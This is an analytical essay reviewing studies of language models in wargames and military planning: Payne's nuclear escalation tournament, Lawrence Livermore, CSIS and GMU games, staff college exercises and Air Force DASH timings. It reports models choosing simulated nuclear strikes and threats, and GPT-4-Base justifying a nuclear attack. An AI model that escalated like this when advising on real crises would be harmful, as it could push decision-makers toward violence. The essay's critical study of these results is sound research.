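"Tactical use" also overstates some of what lies above 450, because two of those rungs are threats. At 850 a state targets the enemy's cities and demands surrender, and at 950 it prepares a strategic strike and gives a last warning. Payne reports three occasions when a state made such a threat and the nuclear threshold had not been crossed. If those were three separate games in which nobody used a weapon later, games with actual nuclear use would fall from 20 to 17. The counts also include accidents, as in GPT-5.2's two strategic wars, so some of the use may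 have been accidental.

The models may not have ranked the rungs as Payne did. In one game Claude justified a strategic threat, rung 850, by saying it would press its advantage while "staying below actual nuclear use". On Payne's ladder, that threat is 400 points above a tactical nuclear strike. A model that threatens a city therefore scores as more aggressive than one that carries out a tactical nuclear strike, which is a defensible ranking but not the only one.

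Payne describes a second figure differently in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), his essay on the study. He writes that opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons. In the paper, 25 per cent refers to all nuclear-level moves, including signals. For moves at 450 or above, the paper reports 18 per cent in its text and 14 per cent (4 of 28) in a table. All three figures support his point that nuclear moves rarely made the opponent back off.

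### A game that pays for escalation

No people played Payne's game, so it can't show that models escalate more than people would. This matters because the rules reward escalation. Each turn, the side that takes the higher action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points wins outright. In Claude's game against itself, one side was almost four points behind on turn five. On turn seven it chose action 850 while its opponent chose action 350, and it won.

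A game can end only in a territorial win, surrender, mutual annihilation or at the turn limit, with no settlement that leaves both sides better off. Payne calls it somewhat alarming that no model picked any of the eight concessions in roughly 650 choices. He suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler reason is that, under the rules, a player who concedes while the opponent advances loses territory. The models chose 45 times to return all forces to their original positions, which most diplomats would call de-escalation, although it counts as neutral on the ladder.

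The briefings also encourage escalation. In the alliance scenario, the leader is told that appearing weak will set off a cascade of defections to the rival. In the regime survival scenario, the leader is told that the nuclear taboo exists for good reason, but that all options must be considered. State Beta's leader is described as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, so Gemini is partly following its assigned role when it plays that leader and calls its unpredictability a tool. The accident rule, which took effect in 18 of the 21 games, can only make an action more severe.

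Payne responds to the worry about priming by pointing out that each model played both states and kept its own style in both. Results from the alliance scenario support him. Claude against Gemini reached 850 within 16 turns, and GPT-5.2 against Claude reached 575, but GPT-5.2 against itself stayed at 125 to the end. These are single games, but they suggest that the same rules and warnings produce different levels of violence depending on which models are playing.

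Payne's study has no human score on the same game. Payne contrasts the models' readiness to cross the nuclear threshold with a human taboo that has held since 1945, and suggests two explanations. Models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, or the taboo may be weaker than it looks, because history includes no great-power crisis in which it broke. The experienced officials who played Proud Prophet also crossed the threshold, so it would be unwise to assume that people playing under Payne's rules would have kept the peace.

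### Models that found a way out

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore, a US national laboratory, expected their models to escalate because models in earlier studies had done so. They set up a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The models set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

In the first version, the two states staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red had an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game went nuclear.

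Escalation in these games may depend on the objectives the game sets rather than on a disposition in the models. Results from Snow Globe and the Taiwan Strait game fit this explanation, because instructions changed how often the models went to war or opened fire.

League and Dawson acknowledge that their test can't settle the matter. They ran each version only a few times, and their test differed from Payne's in at least two ways: it allowed free-form moves and didn't set goals. They don't know which difference kept the first two versions peaceful.

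An invented example shows how little a few runs can establish. Suppose the second and third versions were each run three times, and nuclear weapons were used in all three games with the objective and in none without it. There are 20 ways to pick which three of six games go nuclear, and in 2 of them all three games come from the same version. So if the objective made no difference and three games went nuclear for other reasons, a perfect split in one direction or the other would still occur one time in ten. Three peaceful runs of the first version would strengthen the case that the objective matters, but the evidence would still come from one scenario.

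Running the same model more times would make the result more precise, but it wouldn't show how far the result applies elsewhere. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong weight.

One proposed experiment would use a single scenario and a fixed version of one model, and would test all four combinations of menus or free-form moves, with or without set goals. An estimated few hundred runs would be enough. With 300 runs, half of them with a set goal, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in nuclear use from 30 to about 46 per cent between games without a set goal and games with one. This is the same standard of statistical power applied earlier to the Taiwan Strait teams. The same runs would also show whether a menu by itself raises nuclear use.

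### Training text or the aim of the game

Panda and Reddie suggest that training data may explain the models' escalation. The best-known works on nuclear strategy, by authors such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, explore threats, commitment and resolve. Much less writing deals with how to end a nuclear war after limited use, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them, while their private doubts rarely reach the public record. The training data would therefore contain many more examples of escalation than of restraint.

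They call this explanation plausible but admit that reasoning about how a model weighs its sources is very uncertain. The explanation also predates Payne's tournament. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues offered an early version in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), which tested off-the-shelf models in conflict simulations and found escalatory tendencies in several. According to Discover Magazine, the researchers pointed out that most work in international relations studies how nations escalate, and that the models had probably learned from it.

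The models in that study are now several generations old, but one detail is still useful. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that aligns a model with human preferences, justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Developers usually do this training with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This training may well change how a model acts in a simulated crisis, whatever text it learned from before.

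Payne thinks it does, and suggests that this training gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint, which an approaching defeat could overcome but not remove. Even in its most extreme choices, GPT-5.2 tried to spare population centres. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove the link. Panda and Reddie summarise his hypothesis as the opposite, that the training makes models escalate. If Payne is right, more of this training might raise the threshold for escalation, although his deadline games suggest that a desperate position could still push a model past it.

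Training text cannot be the whole explanation, because the models that found a way out for League and Dawson had presumably been trained on Schelling too. The objective cannot be the whole explanation either, because Claude and GPT-5.2 played Payne's alliance scenario so differently. The two explanations are also compatible. A model may have learned from its training text that states with a dispute to win should escalate, and apply this only when it is given such a dispute. In that case, removing the objective would produce peace without removing the learned association.

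League and Dawson give an example of a model reproducing what it has read. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Their proposed experiment would show how much the objective matters for a single model, but testing whether training explains the behavior also requires changing the training. For example, researchers could train a model further on texts about restraint and war termination, then replay the same games.

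Panda and Reddie also object to calling these games wargames. In their view, a wargame is a method for studying human judgement. Human players bring professional habits and attitudes to risk that they may never have put into words, and the discussion after the game helps reveal why they acted as they did. When models play each other, the data are about the models. Payne's view is close to theirs on this point, since he speaks of "machine psychology".

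League and Dawson accept that games played only by models reveal more about models than about how people would fight. But they expect future decision-makers to be teams of people and AI, and they want to widen the definition of a wargame to cover any decision-maker. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a wargame. A government that plans to take advice from a model has good reason to learn how that model behaves in a crisis, but what its officials do with the advice is a separate question.

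### People facing a rival that relies on AI

The 29 players in the CSIS games each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They played Green State, whose ally Orange State was in a maritime dispute with nuclear-armed Purple State. The designers scripted Purple to escalate in every round, whatever the players did.

Players were randomly assigned to groups, which met in separate rooms and received the same briefing except for one part of the intelligence estimate. For half of the groups, the estimate described how extensive Purple's military AI was compared with their own; for the rest, it left this unknown.

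In round one, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, with six diplomatic, six informational, six military and six economic options of increasing severity. The two groups did not differ significantly in the kinds or severity of responses they chose. More than 60 per cent of players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, and nobody relied on only one.

CSIS nevertheless points to a difference in how the choices were spread across the six levels of severity. The group that knew Purple's capabilities chose options at the lowest level ten times, and the other group did so four times. Mid-range options at level three made up 36 per cent of the first group's choices and 60 per cent of the second's. CSIS interprets this as probing by players who wanted to learn what Purple's AI could do. That may be right, but the average severity was much the same in both groups, and one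 player's three choices are not independent observations.

Purple then struck a naval base and an airfield in Orange State and killed four of Green's military advisers. Players chose a military response and which part of Purple's battle network to attack. A battle network links sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making and weapons. Players who knew about the AI tended to target the decision-making layer, hoping to slow the crisis down, while those who didn't preferred to target the weapons. CSIS bases one of its two major findings on targeting, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant here either.

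In the discussions, some players in the group without information feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms working from outdated data and giving worse advice. Players in the other group avoided the data centres, which are often next to civilian power and telecommunications facilities, because an attack there could kill civilians and widen the war.

The two groups' responses differed significantly in round three, after Purple had launched conventional strikes on early-warning radars, satellites and bomber bases. Players who knew about Purple's AI responded with limited strikes. The others chose a stronger conventional response, still below the nuclear threshold, and argued that escalating now would prevent something worse. Both groups rated the risk of nuclear escalation about equally.

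This is the best evidence in the study that a rival's AI can affect escalation, and CSIS concludes from it that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms raise the risk once fighting has begun. But the report describes at least six comparisons between the groups. With six independent tests at the 5 per cent level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. The players also talked to one another before choosing, so one persuasive player could have swayed everyone in the room.

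The findings of no difference are even weaker. With 14 or 15 players in each group, if 30 per cent of one group chose an option, about 80 per cent of the other would have to choose it for the test to reliably detect the difference. CSIS takes its results to show that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. A sample of 29 players is too small to establish that, although the results do count against the idea that any mention of a rival's AI leads experienced officials to escalate.

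Both groups faced a rival that had AI, so the experiment tests how people respond when they don't know how much AI a rival uses. It doesn't show whether they would have treated a rival without AI differently. Among other improvements, CSIS would like to add a group whose rival has no AI.

A rival's reliance on automation could make people more cautious. *AI Arms and Influence* cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. Someone who believes such a threat may prefer to back down. It is unclear whether that happens in a game against a live opponent, and Payne's models offer little support for it, since they usually answered nuclear moves with moves of their own.

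### People advised by a model

Evidence that models escalate in games doesn't show that their advice makes people escalate. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) notes that militaries already use AI for decision support and says research suggests these systems may lean towards rapid escalation under pressure. Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that models are already advising human strategists and shaping their discussions. This makes it urgent to learn how such advice affects people's decisions, but Payne's tournament didn't test that, because no one in it received advice.

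A simple formula shows what is missing. Let h be the severity of the action that a team would choose unaided, m the severity of the action that the model recommends, and w the weight that the team gives to the recommendation, from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (follow it completely). If the team settles somewhere between the two, the severity of its choice is

h + w × (m − h)

Suppose a team would have chosen an action of severity 4 on a scale of 10, the model recommends a 7, and the team gives the advice a weight of 0.3. The team's choice rises to 4.9. With the same advice and weight, a more hawkish team that would have chosen an 8 comes down to 7.7. An aggressive model can therefore lead people to choose less severe actions if they were even more aggressive to begin with.

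Payne's tournament gives some idea of m in one unusual game, and none of h or w. Even the estimate of m is doubtful, because his models were playing national leaders in a contest whose rules rewarded escalation. An official would more likely ask a model to assess the options, and its answer could be quite different, since the format of the question alone changed how aggressive GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were in the Taiwan Strait game. The weight w may also depend on m, because people might dismiss a recommendation that seems extreme to them and accept a moderate one.

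Rautenbach, writing for the European Leadership Network, argues that people's cognitive biases already favour hawkish choices and that AI decision support is likely to magnify them, for example by shortening the time for a decision or by letting human skills decay. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, is more hopeful and describes the main effect as helping people to think differently about escalation, risk and bargaining. Both arguments concern w and changes in how people reason, and a wargame with an AI adviser could test them.

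A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) on the work of Rivera and colleagues mentions a 2021 study in which wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. The study appears to be Emery's history of the RAND games. People made the moves in those games, so the study can't show the effect of a machine's advice.

Games in which an AI wrongly reports an incoming attack and players then launch weapons come closer to testing whether AI advice leads people to escalate, because the AI's output reaches the people making the decision. But these games measure whether people believe a false warning, not whether they accept a recommendation to escalate when the facts are undisputed. To test that, researchers would need an experiment that deliberately varies the severity of the AI's recommendation. If it included restrained as well as aggressive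 advice, it could also show whether people follow a model's advice to de-escalate as readily as its advice to escalate.

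## The range of options considered

An adviser can change a decision without making it harsher or milder by mentioning a kind of response nobody else had thought of. This adds breadth, the number of different kinds of response that decision-makers consider before they choose. Ten plans to strike the same airfield with different aircraft count as one kind of response, while a strike, a ceasefire offer, a trade embargo and an evacuation count as four.

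More plans, or better ones, don't necessarily mean a wider range of options. In an Air Force experiment that Breaking Defense (2026) covered, 97 per cent of the plans from the best software were viable, compared with 48 per cent of those from human planners, but the software's plans could all have been variations on one idea. A wide range doesn't guarantee a good decision either, since a council can consider a dozen kinds of response and still choose the worst.

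Considering an option also takes more than having it on a list. Someone has to weigh it, if only to reject it.

### Two councils and a stranded destroyer

In December 2023, the National Security Institute at George Mason University gave the same simulated crisis to nine people with government experience and to GPT-4. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes the game turn by turn. The nine people sat as the Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, which makes recommendations to the president and his most senior advisers. GPT-4 played the same nine deputies, given only their job titles, and wrote a joint recommendation. Members of the institute's staff played China and replied to each committee separately. The two committees worked independently, so the game did not test how AI advice affects human decisions.

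Each of the three turns lasted about 40 minutes, including 30 for discussion. The councils ranked seven goals, described their course of action in their own words, and chose actions from a menu of about twenty, ranging from diplomacy to a strategic nuclear strike.

In turn one, an American destroyer, the USS Barry, has broken down near the Taiwan Strait and Chinese coast guard vessels have surrounded it. Gunfire from one of them has driven off an American helicopter. The human council ordered the carrier group to reach the ship, trying other means such as cyber operations before resorting to lethal force. It announced that international law supported its position and that it was considering economic and military measures. GPT-4 told the carrier group to respond only to direct threats and to start no offensive action. It also asked for high-level talks, a public commitment to peace, and contingency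 plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid.

China demanded that the United States leave the region, and the Chinese navy moved to block trade routes to Tokyo and Manila. Cyberattacks brought down Taiwan's internet. Halfway through turn two, both councils learned that China was responsible for the attacks and was jamming GPS signals at the entrance to the strait. The Barry was under way again.

The human council refused to leave. It warned Beijing that the US Navy would put merchant ships under the American flag and escort them through the strait if China kept blocking them. It sent for more warships, sought allied help, and ordered an untraceable cyber operation to stop the jamming. GPT-4 chose to strengthen Taiwan's cyber defences, develop countermeasures to the jamming, and increase diplomatic pressure. It also sanctioned some Chinese commanders and imposed limited trade restrictions,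 taking economic measures a turn before the humans did. It added a communications strategy to counter misinformation and prepared for humanitarian needs on Taiwan.

Before turn three, China cut off $145 billion of electronics exports to the United States, and a laser disabled an American satellite. Chinese troops then took up positions near Kinmen and Matsu, Taiwanese island groups close to the mainland, and China shot down one of its own satellites, leaving debris that hampered American surveillance.

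The human council answered with sanctions much larger than the embargo, including on Xi Jinping, and was ready to cut a major Chinese bank off from the SWIFT payments network. It ordered escorts to begin as soon as feasible if the blockade continued, and warned that it would treat any attack on US forces, including satellites, as an act of war. It told China that the United States would defend the main island of Taiwan. It had decided not to fight for Kinmen and Matsu, which it judged indefensible, but it did not announce this.

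GPT-4 raised military readiness and prepared a rapid response in case China escalated near the islands. Its list also included condemnation in international forums, new markets and production to soften the embargo, better surveillance, work with NASA on the debris, legal action and joint exercises with allies.

Against the human council, China backed down, moved its forces away from the islands and reopened contact between defence officials. Against GPT-4, it invaded Kinmen and Matsu and kept up the blockade to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan. Jaffer and Jones sometimes shorten this to an attack on Taiwan itself, though that had not happened when the game ended.

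### Counting kinds of response

The table sorts the orders that Jaffer and Jones print for each council by kind, and gives the turns in which each kind appeared.

| Kind of response | Human council | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Military readiness and orders to US forces | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Diplomacy and warnings to China | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Public statements | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Work with allies | 2, 3 | 3 |
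| Economic pressure on China | 3 | 2 |
| Offensive cyber operations | 1, 2 | – |
| Naval escorts for merchant ships | 2, 3 | – |
| Cyber defence and measures against jamming | – | 2 |
| Evacuation and humanitarian planning | – | 1, 2 |
| Counter-propaganda | – | 2 |
| Protection of the US economy | – | 3 |
| Surveillance | – | 3 |
| Space debris | – | 3 |
| Legal action | – | 3 |

Sorted this way, GPT-4's responses fell into twelve categories and the human council's into seven, but the gap depends on how narrow the categories are. The CSIS games used only four (diplomatic, informational, military and economic), and both councils covered all four.

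GPT-4's list for turn three also has fewer kinds of option than entries. It has eleven entries, but space debris, diplomacy and public communication each appear twice, so it covers eight kinds. The human council's seven orders that turn covered five kinds.

However, the human list contains only the orders the council settled on after half an hour of discussion, while GPT-4's contains everything the model wrote. The human council considered and rejected a defence of Kinmen and Matsu, for example, and may have dropped other ideas too, so it may have considered more than seven kinds of option.

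Jaffer and Jones single out evacuation and humanitarian plans, a sustained communications campaign at home and abroad, and an effort to counter Chinese propaganda. The human council made public statements about international law but had no plan for keeping the public's support. This omission was relevant because, before turn three, the embargo turned American opinion against the confrontation, and a wave of new social media accounts spread a hashtag calling for the United States to leave Taiwan.

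None of these options had its own box on the menu, so a researcher who compared only the ticked boxes would have missed them.

In discussions afterwards, the human players indicated that they would probably have considered such options, and often adopted them, if their staff or an AI copilot had suggested them. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build such a copilot, but it is easy for a player to agree afterwards that humanitarian planning is a good idea. Real deputies usually come to a meeting with papers that staff in their departments have prepared. If these players had no such papers, the game may show the value of having a staff as much as the value of a language model.

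GPT-4's suggestions were also rather abstract, as Jaffer and Jones acknowledge. "Develop a clear public communication strategy" is a reminder that a council needs a strategy, but the council still has to devise it.

The human council also had ideas that GPT-4 lacked. The idea of escorts came from players who remembered the "Tanker War" of the 1980s, when American warships protected oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. According to a National Security Institute press release, *GMU Scalia Law School's NSI Cyber and Tech Center* (2023), GPT-4 mirrored many of the human responses at a high level, but the humans sometimes drew on history for more novel approaches. The two lists together contain fourteen kinds of response, more than either alone. This is the best argument in the game for combining them, provided that the players would still have thought of the escorts if they had seen GPT-4's list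 first.

### Missing answers and a fixed first priority

The institute also wanted to know what each deputy thought before the group decided. In turn one, GPT-4 ranked the goals of only four of the nine deputies and gave no individual recommendations. In turn two it gave neither rankings nor recommendations for any deputy, and in turn three the staff left out the request by mistake. The staff never repeated a question, to keep the game realistic, so GPT-4 might have answered if asked again. Without those answers, nobody can tell whether the simulated deputies would have disagreed, or whether one of them would have raised something missing from the joint list.

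GPT-4 changed its actions from turn to turn but ranked the protection of US service members first throughout, even after the Barry was moving again. The human council sharply lowered that priority and shifted its focus to access to the strait and a peaceful settlement. Jaffer and Jones ask whether a model can make such a shift without prompting. The questionnaire may partly explain GPT-4's fixed priority, because it listed the protection of service members first, and a model may favour the first item on a list. Shuffling the goals would show whether GPT-4 did. If the fixed priority is real, GPT-4 considered a wide range of actions for a narrow purpose.

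### Whether caution invited the attack

Jaffer and Jones infer that GPT-4's caution encouraged China to attack and that the human council's aggression made China back down. They rely mainly on the post-game review, which indicated that the China team saw the human council as more serious and more willing to use force. The review is useful evidence of what the players believed, but the inference rests on a single decision.

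According to the published account, China made the same moves against the human council as against GPT-4 until the end. The human council threatened lethal force in turn one and naval escorts in turn two, but China still went on to the embargo and the satellite attack. If the council's toughness deterred China, it did so only at the last move.

A split like this could easily arise by chance. If the China team attacked in half of all games, whichever council it faced, then in a single pair of games it would attack the GPT-4 council but not the human one a quarter of the time (½ × ½). If it attacked in only one game in five, the chance would still be 16 per cent (0.2 × 0.8).

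The China team was also not fully separated from the human council, and Jaffer and Jones mention conversations during the council's meetings. Staff who heard people argue for force may have found them more convincing than a numbered list from a model, regardless of the orders themselves. Jaffer, the institute's founder and executive director, chaired the human council, so the staff were playing against their boss. There is no evidence that this changed their decision, but using an outside team would remove the doubt. The players were also Americans, so they may have given China an American's reasons for backing down. Jaffer and Jones acknowledge this risk, known as mirror imaging.

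Even if the councils' messages did cause the difference, caution may be the wrong explanation. The human council made one clear promise, to defend the main island. GPT-4 never told China what would happen if it went further. China then attacked the islands near which GPT-4 was preparing a rapid response, but left them alone in the game where the human council had privately given them up. The China team's review suggests that GPT-4's change came too late to affect the team's view. But the result fits the explanation that only clear commitments deter, and a cautious council can still make them. It could offer talks and avoid firing first while stating exactly which attack would mean war.

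Separating the two explanations would take at least four kinds of council (cautious and clear, cautious and vague, aggressive and clear, aggressive and vague), each playing many times against independent China teams. The China teams would also need the same written objectives. In the crisis that League and Dawson ran between two models, the only nuclear war came after an explicit objective to settle the dispute, so a China team ordered to take Taiwan may attack a council that another team would leave alone.

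### When a longer list helps

People usually recognise a good idea faster than they come up with one, so a list of options is most useful to someone who doesn't know the field. A small number of students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College had access to a language model in four planning exercises during the 2024–25 academic year. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports that they used it most early in planning, when planners try to widen the range of ideas, and when they worked outside their own specialty. An artillery officer was keener to consult it when he had to plan supplies or information operations. Students working within their specialty often found its answers redundant. These findings come from surveys and usage records, which don't show whether the model led planners to consider more options.

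A council has to spend time on every item it takes seriously. In a 30-minute discussion, GPT-4's eleven entries in turn three would get less than three minutes each. If one of them needs twenty minutes, only ten minutes remain for all the others, and the list doesn't show which one needs the extra time.

*AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) argues that language models make complete and balanced plans so easy to produce that staffs can fail to notice that nobody has decided what matters most. Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan, considers this the main danger of using the models in planning. He also describes how his team benefited from that ease. They had models write several competing descriptions of the command's purpose. Each was tidy but failed at a different point, usually because it ranked one of the command's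 roles below another. The planners concluded that the roles didn't fit into a single hierarchy and recommended that the commander keep three separate ones. This is one planner's account, with no comparison group, but the team used the models' alternatives to find the difficult choice, which a single long list may hide.

Even one suggestion at a time can be too much for people who are already busy. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of the defence company CAE guarded a simulated site with and without an assistant that suggested the next step. The suggestions were credible, but the participants made little use of them and performed no better. The assistant distracted them, especially when there were many threats. None of the participants had military experience, and a council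 has more time than a guard, so the result suggests only that an assistant might distract a council too.

A list of options can also narrow the discussion if it arrives too early. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked Donovan, a system running GPT-4o, for a plan early on. The plan ignored resource limits, and the team worked within it for half an hour before noticing. Psychologists call this tendency to stay too close to the first proposal "anchoring". In an Army unit that Modern War Institute describes, the plans officer instead worked out the courses of action without AI, at the map with the commander and the operations officer.

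Wilcox and Metcalf also describe a blind spot that a model shared with its users. In another exercise that month, students planned the US response to a Chinese cyberattack, and neither they nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that models can't make the leap that a truly new situation demands, though they call their evidence anecdotal. That is too much to conclude from one exercise, because the scenario and the students' papers didn't mention Taiwan either, and GPT-4o is now an old model. A user who asks what a plan has left out may get a better answer than one who asks for comments on it.

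If every member of a council consults the same model, each may bring more ideas while the council as a whole considers fewer. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that language models' ideas resembled one another more than those from a crowd of people did, and that people working with models also became more alike. In an invented example, nine deputies each bring three ideas to a meeting, and together they cover fifteen kinds of response. With a model's help, each brings five and feels better prepared, but most of the ideas are the same and together they cover only eight.

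Asking a model to be bolder may not widen the range of options. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, GPT-4o's ideas became much less diverse when researchers had it revise them to be bolder. Diversity improved when people guided the exploration of the problem. Product ideas are very different from crisis options, but the result is a good reason not to assume that every suggestion is a distinct alternative.

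### Counts from the staff colleges

A class exercise in November 2025 came closer to comparing the number of options considered with and without AI. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026), written by instructors and students for Small Wars Journal, describes the exercise. Two groups of 16 officers played through a campaign in the Indo-Pacific while an AI agent worked out the results of each turn. They identified 40 per cent more "risks and branches" than groups without AI. A branch is a variation of a plan for use if events take a different course.

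The article doesn't explain its counting method, and it counts risks and branches together, although only branches are options. The AI groups also completed nine turns in total, while no group without AI completed more than two. Suppose a group without AI found ten risks and branches in two turns, and a group with AI found fourteen in four turns. The AI group would have found 40 per cent more in total but fewer per turn. Playing more turns is a benefit, but it would come from faster adjudication, not from the model's suggestions.

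Another experiment at the college compared a staff of 14 students with two students using AI agents. Both teams did mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out what its orders require. In Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), an instructor and a student rate the AI team's briefing as 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, with 100 per cent meaning an exact match. This scale can reveal omissions, such as the AI team's missing risk assessments, which the article attributes to gaps in the agents' instructions. But a useful idea that the human staff missed wouldn't raise the score, so the score can't show whether AI widened the range of ideas.

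### An experiment on breadth

Jaffer and Jones propose a game between two human councils, only one of which has an AI copilot. To measure the range of options each council considers, researchers would need to run many such games, let players write their own orders, and record the discussions. Players could write down their ideas before seeing the AI's list of options, so that researchers could tell which ideas the list added. A third group of councils would need to receive the same list from human staff, to separate the effect of the list from the effect of its coming from an AI.

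Coders who don't know which councils had help could then sort everything the players discussed into kinds. A simple count would treat a passing remark and a long debate equally, so it would help to weight each kind by the time spent on it. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the discussion that each kind received, the effective number of kinds is

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

A council that divides 30 minutes equally among four kinds of option has an effective number of 4. If it spends 24 minutes on military force and 2 on each of the other three, the effective number falls to about 1.5, even though the council still considered all four kinds.

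To test for crowding out, researchers could give some councils a list of five items and others a list of fifteen that includes the same five. In advance, independent experts would identify one of the five as vital. If a smaller share of the councils with the long list discussed or adopted that item, the extra ten would have crowded it out.

Such a study need not be enormous. For the usual 80 per cent power, the number of councils in each of two groups is roughly

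n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the number of kinds that councils consider, and δ is the difference that researchers want to detect. If σ is 2, about 16 councils per group would be enough to detect an increase of two kinds. Detecting an increase of one kind would take about 63.

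## Speed under time pressure

Examining more options takes more time, and officials in a crisis may have little of it. Armed forces hope that AI can help by writing plans faster. But someone also has to check that a plan would work, and someone with the authority has to decide whether to carry it out. If these steps follow one another, the total time is

time to produce + time to check + time to decide

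Suppose a staff takes 20 minutes to write a plan, 4 to check it and 6 to get a decision, for a total of 30 minutes. A tool that writes the plan in ten seconds is 120 times as fast at writing, but checking the plan and getting a decision still take ten minutes, so the whole process is only about three times as fast. The gain may be smaller still, because people who write a plan themselves find many of its mistakes along the way, so a machine's plan may need a longer check. If checking takes 20 minutes longer than before, the tool saves no time.

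### What the Air Force timed

The US Air Force has timed such tools in DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. The experiments test battle management, in which officers direct aircraft, weapons and sensors during a fight. Unlike a council in a political crisis, the players don't have to decide whether to go to war or what to offer an opponent. According to DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site, the Air Force divides command and control into 52 functions, 13 of them in battle management. Each 2025 experiment concentrated on one function.

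Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports the Air Force's claim that a staff made decisions seven times as fast in DASH-1. Battle managers first played a combat scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the prototypes, according to ExecutiveGov, a government contracting news site. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice.

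DASH-2, in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a target. This can be slow because a strike may need weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence, and a data link between them. Six companies and a team of military programmers watched crews work without AI, then had two weeks to build tools for the crews.

The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports the official results. The AI tools answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than human-only teams. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. The department describes the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. It adds that, in one case, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than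 90 per cent. The higher figure appears to be an estimate.

Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiments, told reporters in September 2025 that people had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the tools ten in about eight seconds, but that not all of the AI's plans would work. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle and therefore harder to catch. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example that a tool might recommend a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He thought longer development would fix such mistakes, but that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

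Claude's account is compatible with the official one, because people make mistakes too. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, said the software's error rates were similar to human ones, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). But at the same error rate, a tool that writes many more plans also produces many more bad ones. If 70 per cent are valid, a crew that writes three plans will have about one bad plan to find, while a crew given 300 by a tool will have about 90.

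The published figures are hard to reconcile because ten plans compared with three is roughly a threefold increase, not a thirtyfold one. The two figures may describe different tools or different parts of the experiment.

### The best tool against typical crews

In DASH-3, in September 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had to write full courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. This is the experiment in which 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48 per cent of the human ones. People typically took around 19 minutes and the tools less than a minute, according to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article by the Air Force's public affairs staff. (Henley also quotes Ohlund as saying that the tools were up to 90 per cent faster, but cutting 90 per cent from 19 minutes would leave almost two.)

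The Air Force has not published the number of players or plans behind these percentages. If the human figure came from 25 plans, 12 of them viable, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 20 percentage points. The Air Force also has not said who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. Judges who knew might have been harsher on one group.

The weaker tools' results are also missing, which makes AI look better in the comparison. Henley compares the best tool with the typical performance of the people. If seven equally good tools each produced viable plans 70 per cent of the time, and judges rated 30 plans from each, the luckiest tool would score about 81 per cent on average. Those extra 11 points are too few to explain a gap of 49, so the best tool probably did outperform the crews on these problems. But the gap would be smaller if the comparison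 used the average tool or the best crew. An air force choosing software does need to know how good the best tool is, and could find out by testing the winner again on new problems.

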